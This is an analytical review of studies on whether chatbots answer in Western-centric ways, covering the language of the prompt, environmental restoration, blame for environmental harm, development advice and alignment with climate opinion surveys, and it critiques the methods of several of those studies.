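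These are mostly differences in manner. None of the four axes measures whether Claude puts family above personal choice, or religion above science. Together they account for only 15 percent of the variation in the values expressed, and English and Russian fall on the same side, which doesn't fit a split between the West and the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and it may label warmth differently in different languages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but doesn't rule out some remaining bias. The company doesn't know which properties of its training data cause the differences or how many of those differences users would want.

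Hindi speakers may prefer a warmer answer, but some models also seem to give them worse advice. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five small and medium-sized open models 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. None of the requests mentioned a culture. An LLM judge scored the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was simply biased against Hindi, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi ones did seem to be worse.

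Jain and Chopra also translated all the answers into English and had a judge guess which culture each one reflected. Most of the guesses matched the original language. This is some of the better evidence for the "multitude" expectation, because the judge couldn't rely on the language of the answer. But local details don't show that an answer reflects local values, since it can mention rupees and an Indian university and still advise a student to ignore her parents' wishes. The same problem applies to the 24-language study of Japan's popularity, where the countries named also usually followed the language of the question.

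A larger test, *Found in Translation* (2025), compared the information and empathy in answers from 12 models in 30 languages. Both could be highly inconsistent, especially in open models and in less-represented language families and scripts. Survey results can also reflect a model's language skill. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found that differences in the values models expressed on Hofstede's questionnaire were correlated with differences in how well they generated text.

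Translation can also produce a difference, because the official Spanish version of a questionnaire may differ slightly in meaning from the English one. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaced the official Spanish and French versions of a political questionnaire with other translations, and also reworded the questions within each language while trying to keep the meaning. A difference between Spanish and English is stronger evidence of a language effect if it persists across translations and is larger than the effect of rewording.

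### Climate answers in four languages

There is much less research on how chatbots answer environmental questions in different languages. In a small project at the University of British Columbia, students asked ChatGPT ten questions about climate change in English, German, Hindi and Spanish, including who is most responsible for it and what role technology should play. They compared the themes of the answers by reading them, without counting or statistical tests. They describe the project in a poster, *Assessing Large Language Models as Climate Tools*, by Dash, Cardenas and Provost, and in an article, *Climate Change Rooted in Language*, by Provost, Cardenas and Dash (2025).

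The German answers largely overlapped with the English ones but focused more on economic losses, favoured technological solutions and put less blame on oil and gas. The Hindi answers differed most: they emphasised air pollution and water quality, gave fewer figures and avoided blaming particular countries. The Spanish answers focused more on raising awareness and on what individuals should do, and were less precise than the English ones.

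The emphasis on air pollution in Hindi looks like useful adaptation, given how polluted the air is in many Indian cities. The tendency not to name countries is harder to explain by Indian values, because Indian governments have long argued that rich countries caused most of the warming and should do most to stop it. A Hindi answer that leaves this out is further from a prominent Indian view of the problem, even though it has more local detail. Similarly, nothing shows that Spanish speakers prefer individual action to government policy. The project covers one model and a few answers, so some of these contrasts may be chance, and the model may have left out figures simply because it is weaker in Hindi and Spanish.

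### Do the answers move towards the speakers' values?

The strongest case that answers change with the language of the question comes from a 2025 study in which Lu, Song and Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan, both models emphasised relationships with others and holistic thinking when the questions were in Chinese, and independence and analysis when they were in English. These shifts match the usual findings about people in China and the United States. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the study's conclusion.

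Other comparisons of English and Chinese have found less change between languages. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), GPT and DeepSeek each changed significantly on two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, but most models showed no significant change on most dimensions. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested whether Chinese prompts helped models predict Chinese opinion. The prompts brought no significant improvement overall, though they helped most models on questions about capitalism and helped GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 on questions about individualism.

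The broadest test is *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, by Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026). They asked GPT-4o mini to rate actions such as divorce, bribery and euthanasia by how justifiable they are, in the languages each country's respondents had used to answer the World Values Survey (WVS) or its European sister survey. They repeated each question ten times and averaged the scores. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the scores by the share of questionnaires in each language.

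The model's answers varied substantially by language. But they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and other personal matters, the answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of Western publics. The model condemned tax evasion and bribery almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

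Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of some errors. They write that the model was stricter than non-Western publics on personal matters. That is hard to reconcile with its answers being near Western values, because non-Western publics are mostly stricter than Western ones. It seems more likely that a sign was reversed. The method also can't distinguish Mexican answers from Argentine ones, because it uses the same Spanish prompt for both. Poor agreement with publics outside the West doesn't show that English prompts would have done any better.

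Eriksson and colleagues tested prompts about everyday norms in four societies, using four languages. Answers varied more between societies when the prompts were in languages other than English. In two of the four models, the extra variation brought the answers closer to the real differences between societies, but in the other two it didn't. Better language skills may not make answers match local values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) examines whether more capable models do so, and Mehmetcik cites it as finding no consistent relationship between fluency and cultural alignment.

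For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) ran a test closer to ordinary use. She paid translators to put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language. In every language, most answers were liberal and secular. When the prompt was "My son says that he is gay. I don't believe in that", ChatGPT gave much the same advice in Arabic, Chinese and English, which was to listen without judgement and reconsider.

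One exception was a question about attending a protest. DeepSeek reliably tried to dissuade the user from going when asked in Chinese, but not in English. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so state media in the training text can't be the whole explanation. Piper also noticed that Claude wrote out its reasoning in English before answering in the user's language. If other models do the same, that could explain why their answers are so alike across languages, and why some older models without this step varied more.

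Asking in one's own language is therefore an unreliable way to avoid Western framing. The answers often have local examples and a different tone, and sometimes reflect local values, but in languages such as Hindi and Swahili they can be worse. Stating one's country seems to have a larger effect. In Venkata's study of personal advice, naming India in an English question changed the answers far more than switching to the user's language did.

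## Whose knowledge and which solutions appear in answers about the environment?

In 2023, a research team asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration, the repair of damaged forests, wetlands and other land, and repeated each question 1,000 times. The answers over-represented Western male academics and gave little space to knowledge from the Global South and from Indigenous peoples, according to a research review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The team tested GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the percentages are out of date, but the study is still one of the most detailed counts of whom a chatbot names when asked about the environment.

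### Who counts as an expert on restoring land

Ten of the questions were about knowledge, such as who the main experts are and which projects are relevant. ChatGPT mentioned 145 countries in its 10,000 answers to these questions, but about two-thirds of the mentions were of the United States, Canada, Australia and Europe. High-income countries appeared 7.8 times as often as low- and lower-middle-income countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had 6.1 percent of the mentions and South Asia 1.8 percent.

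The researchers calculated these figures by counting the countries in ChatGPT's answers, which doesn't show where the information came from. They describe the figures as shares of ChatGPT's sources, but the model didn't look anything up.

Of the experts ChatGPT named, 66 percent were based in the United States and 3.6 percent in low- or lower-middle-income countries. When the researchers checked 150 of the names by hand, 57 had the wrong name or affiliation, or no connection with restoration. An invented professor at an American university is evidence of what the model associates with experts, rather than of whose work it learned from.

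Ten more questions asked who takes part in restoration. ChatGPT named 265 organisations, often large international charities such as the World Wide Fund for Nature (9.8 percent of mentions) and government agencies, especially American ones. Indigenous and community groups together accounted for 2 percent of mentions. That figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers coded only organisations with at least ten mentions, which would exclude any local groups named only a few times each.

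To judge whether ChatGPT's geographic coverage was fair, the researchers compared each country's share of the mentions with its share of all the land that countries had officially pledged to restore, for example under the Bonn Challenge, an international restoration campaign. A country with 4 percent of the pledged land and 1 percent of the mentions would be under-represented. ChatGPT never mentioned almost a quarter of the 81 countries with pledges, and most of the omitted countries were poorer. It did describe 40 high-income countries that had made no pledge.

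Many countries with pledges were missing from the 10,000 answers, but the questions were mostly about existing expertise and experience, which pledges don't measure. A country can promise to restore millions of hectares before it has restored any, and another can have decades of experience with wetlands and no pledge. The pledge schemes are also largely about forests, so the comparison favours a focus on forests, which the same researchers criticise elsewhere in the study.

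The 30,000 answers also cover only 30 questions. Asking each question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how GPT-3.5 answers that question, but not of how it answers others. Asking "Who are the main experts?" also encourages a list of famous people, whereas a farmer who asks how to stop a gully from growing might get an answer with no names in it.

### More countries, the same shares

Largely the same team then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 20 questions, again 1,000 times each, for a total of 40,000 answers. GPT-4 wrote in more detail, invented fewer experts and mentioned countries 1.5 times as often.

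| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that only this model named | 4 | 33 |
| Share of mentions for the most-named 8% of countries | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Share of mentions for high- and upper-middle-income countries | At least 88% | At least 88% |
| Share of listed experts based in the United States | 73% | 57% |

A longer list of countries can leave the balance between them unchanged. Suppose the older model mentions countries 1,000 times, with 880 mentions for the richer groups and 20 for low-income countries. If the newer model makes 1,500 mentions and the shares stay the same, the richer groups get 1,320 and the low-income countries 30. The richer groups have gained 440 mentions and the low-income countries 10, so the ratio is still 44 to 1. New countries can join the list with a few mentions each and barely affect the shares. GPT-4 probably named more countries because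 its answers were longer, while still mentioning much the same countries most often.

The share of American experts fell from 73 to 57 percent, but much of the difference went to other rich countries. Experts from the newly added countries, which included Germany, Denmark, Japan, India and Chile, together made up only 9 percent of the list.

The audit's summary gives 88 percent as the share of high-income countries alone, but in the results that figure also includes upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil and China, which makes it weaker evidence of a Northern bias. The share of Indigenous organisations was 10 percent for GPT-4, compared with 2 percent for Indigenous and community groups in the earlier audit. The new model probably doesn't explain the increase, since the share rose only slightly between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers may have sorted organisations differently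 the second time.

### Is the published record any more balanced?

A chatbot that reproduced the scientific literature perfectly would still name rich countries too often relative to their population or pledges. Schäfer and colleagues cite a map of climate adaptation research that has extensive evidence from richer countries and little from poorer ones. Language adds to the gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) cites research finding that international reviews largely ignore work in languages other than English, even though such work makes up 65 percent of the references in national biodiversity assessments.

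That study tested models on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of species and their risk of extinction, and concluded that they tend to reproduce existing gaps in conservation knowledge. The match isn't exact, because scientists and donors pay more attention to mammals than to amphibians, but the models were more accurate about where amphibians live (59.2 percent correct, against 51 percent for mammals). This is probably because many amphibian species each live in a single small area, which makes the question easier.

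Neither restoration audit compared ChatGPT's answers with the literature, so they can't show whether the model exaggerated a skew in the literature or reproduced it. The researchers call for a count of the actual experts in each region. Exaggeration is quite possible. Suppose Americans wrote 40 percent of all restoration papers and no other country's researchers wrote more than 5 percent. A model that always gave the most likely answer would name an American every time someone asked for the leading expert, even if it had learned the proportions perfectly.

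A study of chatbots that search the web has a proper baseline, although it is about news and not the environment. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked up 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries. They used three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four AI services (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok), and varied the language of the query and the user's location. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the models had to search.

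Most of the news that the search engines returned to local users was already foreign, with only 41.3 percent coming from domestic sources. For the AI services, the domestic share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, or roughly 30 to 38 percent. They also drew on a less diverse set of news sites.

Kerche and colleagues counted the websites that the services returned, so their figures are better evidence about sources than the country names in GPT-3.5's answers. But the result may not apply to questions about soil, where the alternative to a local newspaper is a journal article or a UN manual. The share of domestic news was inconsistent for tourists, emigrants and other users. A foreign outlet can also interview local people, and a domestic one can reprint a foreign agency's story.

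### Who causes the damage and who suffers from it

An answer can mention many African countries and still blame the wrong people for their problems. *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* (2025), by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, examines whom chatbots blame, among other things. The team wrote 14 prompts for each of nine problems, including climate change, deforestation, soil erosion, water scarcity and plastic in the sea. The prompts covered each problem's definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each put every prompt to four chatbots, which produced 1,512 answers (14 × 9 × 4 × 3). The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2.

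The team coded the answers for types of bias, using a list they had compiled from earlier studies, and counted particular words. To study blame, they asked who causes a problem, who is most responsible for it, and whether the chatbot could "name some names", then counted the actors mentioned. The chatbots named governments most often, gave businesses some of the responsibility, and overlooked investors and banks. When asked about solutions, they again emphasised governments and public policy, and rarely mentioned businesses or investors.

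A word count can't fully separate blame from duty, because "responsible" can mean either. An answer that says governments are responsible for regulating fishing fleets adds one to the count for governments without blaming them for overfishing. Blaming governments is also not obviously Western. Blaming the Brazilian government for deforestation, without mentioning the foreign buyers of beef and soya, shifts responsibility to the South, while blaming the American government for carbon emissions shifts it to the North. The published counts by actor don't distinguish these cases.

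The chatbots relied mainly on figures from scientists in industrialised countries and played down local and Indigenous knowledge. Yet they often mentioned Indigenous peoples as victims of climate change and biodiversity loss, as van der Ven writes in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* Together with the 2 percent in the restoration audit, this suggests that chatbots of that generation more readily presented Indigenous peoples as victims of environmental damage than as people who know how to repair it.

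Van der Ven also objects that the chatbots rarely described women and Black people as vulnerable, and that nearly all the answers lacked the term "environmental justice". These standards are themselves partly North American. The term comes from the American movement against toxic waste in Black neighbourhoods, and an answer could explain without it that poor countries suffer most from warming they did little to cause. "Black people" is also not a very useful category of vulnerable people in Mali.

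Stories written by ChatGPT show a similar pattern. In March 2023, researchers repeatedly asked the free version to "write a story on climate change" and stopped after 14 stories, when further ones added nothing new. All of them began "Once upon a time", and all but one ended well. In most, people grow careless and burn too much fuel, which leads to disasters. Activists, governments and companies then work together, and clean technology restores the planet. Schäfer and colleagues note that such stories agree with the scientific consensus but neglect climate justice.

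In these stories, specific actors solve the problem, but its cause is only "humans" or "the people of the world". This spreads the blame evenly, although an average American causes many times the emissions of an average Malian. It resembles the Eurocentric habit of presenting something particular as universal.

But the request for a story probably explains part of this, because fairy tales tend to have a moral and rarely mention industries such as oil. When asked for a story about climate justice that November, ChatGPT wrote about poor communities suffering the most, and in one case about a rich elite living in air-conditioned luxury. GPT-3.5 could evidently write about unequal harm but left it out by default.

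*Silenced by design* (2026), an article in *Discourse & Society*, goes further and argues that language models often reproduce the Global North's perspectives on the climate crisis, marginalize justice-oriented voices and thereby make climate misinformation easier. The fairy tales don't support the claim about misinformation, because the researchers found no significant misinformation in them, and leaving out who emitted the most makes a story incomplete rather than false.

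Newer models do name culprits, at least when asked about causes. In May 2026, a researcher in Malta put eight questions about overbuilding on the island to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and DeepSeek, three times each. When the question was about ecological consequences, 92 percent of the coded statements described ecological damage such as lost habitats. When the question was why overbuilding persists, two-thirds of the statements concerned causes, such as property speculation, weak regulation and an economy that depends on construction. The models often named the planning authority, developers and environmental groups. Scientists and EU institutions were often missing from answers where the researcher expected them.

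This is evidence that chatbots don't always turn political conflicts into technical problems. It doesn't show that the models have improved since 2023, because a planning dispute in one small country is a different subject from deforestation or climate change. Malta is also in the European Union, so the study can't show whether chatbot answers would be as direct about who profits from a mine in Zambia.

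### Trees, awareness campaigns and a development checklist

In the restoration audit, GPT-3.5 mainly recommended trees, which accounted for almost 92 percent of its mentions of plant types. Planting made up 46 percent of the techniques, and the model hardly mentioned direct seeding or agroforestry, which combines trees with crops or livestock. Only 2.3 percent of the content covered the harm restoration can do, although planting trees on natural grassland can damage it.

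Forests and wetlands made up more than two-thirds of the ecosystems mentioned, while savannas and drylands made up 0.3 percent each. The model's default answers would therefore have been of little use to a villager in the Sahel, which is mostly savanna and dryland. Zaï pits and regrowth from living stumps, two methods of restoring land there, are also different from tree planting.

The preference for trees is less clearly Western. Large planting schemes are popular with the UN and with governments on every continent, and the African Union's programme to restore 100 million hectares is called the African Forest Landscape Restoration Initiative. GPT-3.5's answers seem to reflect a global trend in restoration policy that suits dry countries badly.

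Van der Ven and colleagues found that the four chatbots they tested generally recommended small steps, such as public awareness, education and greener technology, and avoided anything that would upset the economic or political order. Anthropocene reports that van der Ven was surprised by how often they suggested awareness campaigns, since there is overwhelming evidence that these don't work. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were as biased as the older models.

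*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) offers the explanation that language models learn from past text, so at their default settings they are less likely to suggest solutions that past text doesn't contain. This explains the absence of new ideas better than the absence of old ones. People have written a great deal about ending economic growth and the legacy of colonialism, so those ideas must be missing because they are less common than awareness campaigns, or because post-training discourages them.

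A more recent test covers questions about development. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. They asked four questions, including "What do developing countries need?" and "How can African countries achieve development?", which gave them 16 answers. (A larger part of the study had the chatbots write stories about people with South African names.)

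All four chatbots gave much the same list in answer to the question about needs: better governance, infrastructure, education, a more varied economy, technology and resilience to climate change. They often warned that words like "underdeveloped" are problematic but still used them. None presented the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. None mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or the Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere's *ujamaa*, a form of socialism based on village communities. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, author of *Dead Aid*, appeared once, in an answer from Claude.

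McKenna and Tshuma call their study small and exploratory, and it covers only 16 answers. It also doesn't report how often the chatbots named Western theorists for comparison. The chatbots were asked what countries need, not who has written about it, and if they named no economists at all, the absence of Amin is not a sign of bias against African ones. They could also hardly avoid the word "underdeveloped" when the question used it. The stronger evidence is that four chatbots from four companies gave nearly the same advice, all of it from what McKenna and Tshuma recognise as the World Bank's framework.

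### Western or merely mainstream?

Leaving out radical ideas makes a chatbot conventional, but it is doubtful evidence of Western bias. Several of these complaints treat it as a sign of such bias, yet degrowth, a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, is a largely European idea. The term comes from French debates of the 1970s, and many of its best-known advocates work at European universities. Governments in Africa and Asia mostly want more growth.

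It is more useful to test whether chatbots omit ideas that are mainstream outside the West. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. Poorer countries have defended this principle in negotiations ever since. A chatbot that explains what "we" must do about the climate without mentioning it presents rich countries' preferred framing as everyone's. Counting how often chatbots mention this principle unprompted would be better evidence of Western-centric framing than counting how often they mention degrowth.

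The same test gives different results for the omissions that McKenna and Tshuma list. Rodney and Fanon are famous, but their ideas don't guide most African finance ministries. Agenda 2063 does represent mainstream African opinion, since it is the African Union's official long-term plan. McKenna and Tshuma found no real engagement with it in the answers. But the plan calls for railways, power plants, industry and a continental free-trade area, and much of that would fit on the chatbots' checklist. The chatbots may have given advice that many African governments agree with, without mentioning that Africans had proposed it too.

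Moyo is an awkward example for the opposite reason. McKenna and Tshuma describe the link between aid and colonialism as her key argument, but *Dead Aid* is mainly a case for replacing aid with trade, investment and borrowing on financial markets. Giving her more space would have made an answer more African without making it less capitalist.

### Human-centred language

Some researchers also count the habit of describing nature by its usefulness to people as a Western bias. Grasso and Locci, in *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*, trace this habit to a division between nature and culture that goes back to Plato. In each of three languages, they gave GPT-4o 50 prompts, such as "What are animals for?" and "Provide a description of cows". Some prompts were neutral, and others asked for a human-centred or a nature-centred viewpoint.

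The researchers then compiled a glossary of 424 terms that reflect a human-centred view, such as "meat", "leather" and "tourism". After removing very common words such as "the" from the answers, they calculated what share of the remaining words in each set appeared in the glossary.

| Language | Human-centred prompts | Neutral prompts | Nature-centred prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2% | 37.1% | 29.7% |
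| Italian | 43.4% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| German | 35.1% | 21.3% | 14.3% |

Grasso and Locci report 13.1 percent human-centred vocabulary for nature-centred prompts in Italian, but their counts (3,282 matches among 12,319 words) give 26.6 percent. They seem to have used the figure for distinct words by mistake. With the corrected figure, asking for a nature-centred view in Italian didn't reduce human-centred vocabulary compared with a neutral prompt.

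The glossary is a crude measure. Grasso and Locci took its terms from the most frequent phrases in the human-centred answers, so those answers were bound to score highest. A word such as "meat" also counts as human-centred even in a sentence that criticises meat production. The question "What are animals for?" is not really neutral, because it assumes that animals have a purpose. Even so, the neutral answers contained a lot of human-centred language, such as descriptions of soil as a basis for farming and construction, with little about its ecological role.

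All three languages are European, so the test can't show whether this habit is Western. There is good reason to treat the two separately, since a farmer in Niger who values a tree for its firewood, fodder and shade has a human-centred view of it, as does a timber company in Oregon. A nature-centred answer can be Western too. Colonial governments in Africa created wildlife reserves by removing the people who lived there, and some conservationists still regard herders mainly as a threat to wildlife. A chatbot that advised keeping Maasai cattle out of a park to protect its grass would score well on Grasso and Locci's measure, but many Maasai would recognise the argument as one used to exclude them from their land.

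## Do chatbots' opinions on climate and sustainability resemble those of Western publics?

In surveys, most models that researchers have tested express more concern about climate change than the average person does, so their answers don't much resemble those of Western publics or any other public. On moral values, by contrast, chatbots' default answers usually lean towards those of Western countries.

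The broadest comparison, *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025), uses the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, a telephone survey by the UN Development Programme and the University of Oxford. The survey reached more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, and the published data cover 72 of those countries.

### Eight models and 72 countries

Five of the eight models are American (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini), two are Chinese (Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B) and one is French (Ministral 8B). The researchers asked them the survey's 15 questions in English, allowed only a one-letter answer and recorded the probability of each letter. They then calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance (from 0 to 1) between each model's answers and each country's.

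A model with Western opinions should give answers closer to public opinion in the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) than in other groups of countries. Locatelli and colleagues compared the G7 with the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), six oil exporters and five Southeast Asian countries, and found no clear lean towards any group. The models' answers also didn't reliably resemble those of the public in their home country. Qwen's answers, for example, differed notably from those of Chinese respondents.

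All the models were far from every country. The median distance between a model and its nearest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between similar countries. The distances also varied a lot between questions, so a model could match a country on one subject and differ widely from it on another.

A model that always gives the majority's answer can still be this far from public opinion. Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues (2024) report in the *Peoples Climate Vote Report 2024* that 80 percent of people worldwide want their country to strengthen its climate commitments. If a model puts all its probability on "strengthen", its distance from world opinion on this question is 0.33. The distance falls to 0.24 for the UN's group of least developed countries, where 89 percent want stronger commitments, and rises to 0.44 for the United States, where 66 percent do.

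Several other questions show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each answer. The regional figures in the last row come from a summary by the University of Oxford.

| Answer | Least developed countries | World | Northern America |
|---|---|---|---|
| My country should give more protection from extreme weather | 89% | 78% | 57% |
| Schools should teach more about climate change | 93% | 80% | 66% |
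| Climate change has affected my family's big decisions | 74% | 69% | 42% |

The pattern has exceptions. Support for a quick move away from fossil fuels is 89 percent in both Italy and Nigeria, but 38 percent in Morocco and 33 percent in Laos. Western countries also differ. Among the large emitters in the survey, Italy has the most support for stronger climate commitments (93 percent), while the United States and Russia have the least. Western publics share no single opinion on climate policy that a model could match, which may be one reason Locatelli and colleagues found no lean towards the G7.

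### What the models' answers mean

Many of the survey's questions make little sense for a machine. Eleven of the 15 are about the respondent's own country, community, family or recent thoughts. One of these is about how well "your country" is addressing climate change, which is unclear for a model with no assigned country. This question affected the overall pattern of distances more than any other. The models' answers were much closer to people's on whether countries should cooperate on climate change and whether schools should teach more about it. Some of the 0.34 may therefore come from the unsuitable questions rather than the models' opinions.

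All eight models also tended to favor the option closest in meaning to the question. This tendency may be unrelated to climate change, although sensible answers often resemble the question anyway.

Locatelli and colleagues looked for questions that countries tend to answer in similar ways and found three groups: future policy, the effects of climate change on daily life, and how well governments and businesses are doing now. On future policy and daily life, most models expressed more concern than most countries did, although Llama expressed less concern about daily life. On current efforts, the models' scores ranged widely, from 3.99 for DeepSeek to 7.73 for Grok-2. The researchers treat a low score as a sign of concern in all three groups, but on current efforts it means that the model rated governments and businesses as doing well, which is closer to the opposite.

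Six of the eight models were small, and all are now old. One-letter answers in English are also weak evidence of what the same models would write to a user in Hindi or Portuguese.

### Answering as a citizen of another country

The researchers then told GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to answer as "a typical citizen" of each country. This often brought the answers closer to that country's, especially for GPT-4o. It didn't work for Pakistan, and in some cases the answers moved further away. Llama's answers got no closer to those of several countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Locatelli and colleagues suggest this may be because the model is small and only about 8 percent of its training text is multilingual.

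Llama's failures are better evidence of a skew towards rich countries than the default answers are, but they concern what a model knows about a public, not which opinions it expresses. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested what models know about the public in 125 countries. In a Gallup survey, 69 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people thought that only 43 percent of others were. The study asked four models to estimate, for each country, how many people others thought were willing to give.

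All four models made larger errors for poorer countries and for countries with fewer internet users. But national income explained only 11 to 27 percent of the variation in the errors, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points when given only the country's name. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries. With their basic prompt, a country's wealth did not consistently predict how accurate the imitations were. Models thus seem somewhat more accurate about climate opinion in rich countries, but not in every test.

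### Greener than Germans

*Greener Than Humans?* covers more and newer models. It compared 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the 2,552 people who took Germany's 2024 environmental awareness survey. Seven statements measure feelings, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. Ten more measure opinions about environmental issues, such as the view that the industrialised world reached the natural limits of growth long ago. The researchers call this second scale "cognition", but it doesn't measure factual knowledge.

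Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, four scored below it on both, and the other eight had mixed results. The differences are modest, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average, as are about two-thirds of Germans. Both Grok models were among the six lowest.

The researchers found no clear link between a model's scores and its size, release date or developer's country. They also calculated that following a model's advice on heating, electricity, transport and food could save a person from less than one tonne to about five tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, depending on the model. The top eight and the bottom four each included American, Chinese, French and German models.

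A comparison with Germany alone can't show a Western bias. Suppose Germans score 7 out of 10 and a model scores 8. The model is closer to Kenyan opinion if Kenyans would also score 8, but closer to German opinion if they would score 5. Nobody has put these questions to Kenyans, so either is possible. The Peoples' Climate Vote suggests that being greener than Germans is not unusual, at least on some subjects. In that survey, 55 percent of Germans want more protection for people at risk from extreme weather, compared with a world average of 78 percent.

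But the German survey could also hide a Western bias, because its questions suit a rich country. One statement is that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. Agreeing with it means something different in Niger, where most people are poor and emit very little. A model with a high score might have views closer to those of a German environmentalist than to those of a farmer whose crops have failed.

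The models' opinions also shifted with the user's stated identity. The researchers asked three models the same questions after a line such as "I am a CFO", using six professional roles, and measured how far the answers moved on the two ten-point scales. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.93 points, Grok 4.1's by 1.63 and GPT-5.2's by 0.74. Claude's moved less (1.68) when the prompt gave the role to the model instead, as in "You are a CFO". Answers were greener when the identity in the prompt was an environmental charity worker and less green when it was an economic liberal.

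None of these identities was a nationality, so the test can't show what happens when a user mentions living in Lagos. It does show that a model's score on an environmental survey may not match the opinions it gives a particular user. Two users in the same country could hear quite different opinions if they mention their jobs.

### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on technology

Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave ten models from American, Chinese and French developers two surveys on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues to answer as investors. Every model reported high concern about climate change, while American retail investors were spread across low, moderate and high concern. When asked why they would invest in ESG funds, the models answered 61 percent of the time that it is the right thing to do. The retail investors' most common answer,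 given by 48 percent, was that they had no specific reason, which no model chose.

Whatever their developer's country, the models also rated environmental and social performance as more important to a company's value than professional fund managers did. If American training had simply given the models American opinions, we would expect them to be less concerned and much more divided.

*Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models on a narrower subject, the relationship between AI and sustainability. The researchers gave each questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. On a six-point scale for whether AI and sustainability go well together, GPT-4o had the lowest average, 2.86, and Llama the highest, 5.52. Both are American models, and the French and Chinese ones, Mistral and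 DeepSeek, scored in between.

The models' answers also differed on which institutions to trust. Answers from GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies to use AI for sustainable development, while those from Llama and Mistral favoured international research organisations. A group of 105 people had the most confidence in universities and research organisations and the least in governments and companies. The researchers recruited them through social media, so they don't represent any country's public.

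In a final task, each model divided a budget of one million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising. All five gave more to the supply chain, from 541,000 for DeepSeek to 727,500 for Llama. The questionnaires were in English and had fixed answers. The prompts also banned words such as "however" and any negative sentences about the subject, which left the models little room to express doubt.

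These results are compatible with those of Li and Yu. The models' answers presented sustainability as important but differed on whether AI would help and which institutions to trust with it. A company that asks two American models for a sustainability plan might therefore get quite different advice, even though both would describe the problem as serious.

### Flattened American opinions

Even models that lean towards American views can misrepresent what Americans think. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, profiles of 978 of the respondents to a December 2024 survey. Each profile listed the person's age, race, gender, education, income, politics, region and religiosity, and the models answered 20 climate questions as that person.

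The models' answers varied about 28 percent less than people's. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a model with no randomness gives two people with the same profile the same answer even if they disagree. But the models also tended to make less concerned groups seem more concerned than they were, and more concerned groups less so. The largest error for any group was an exception to this pattern. The models made very conservative people seem even less concerned than they were.

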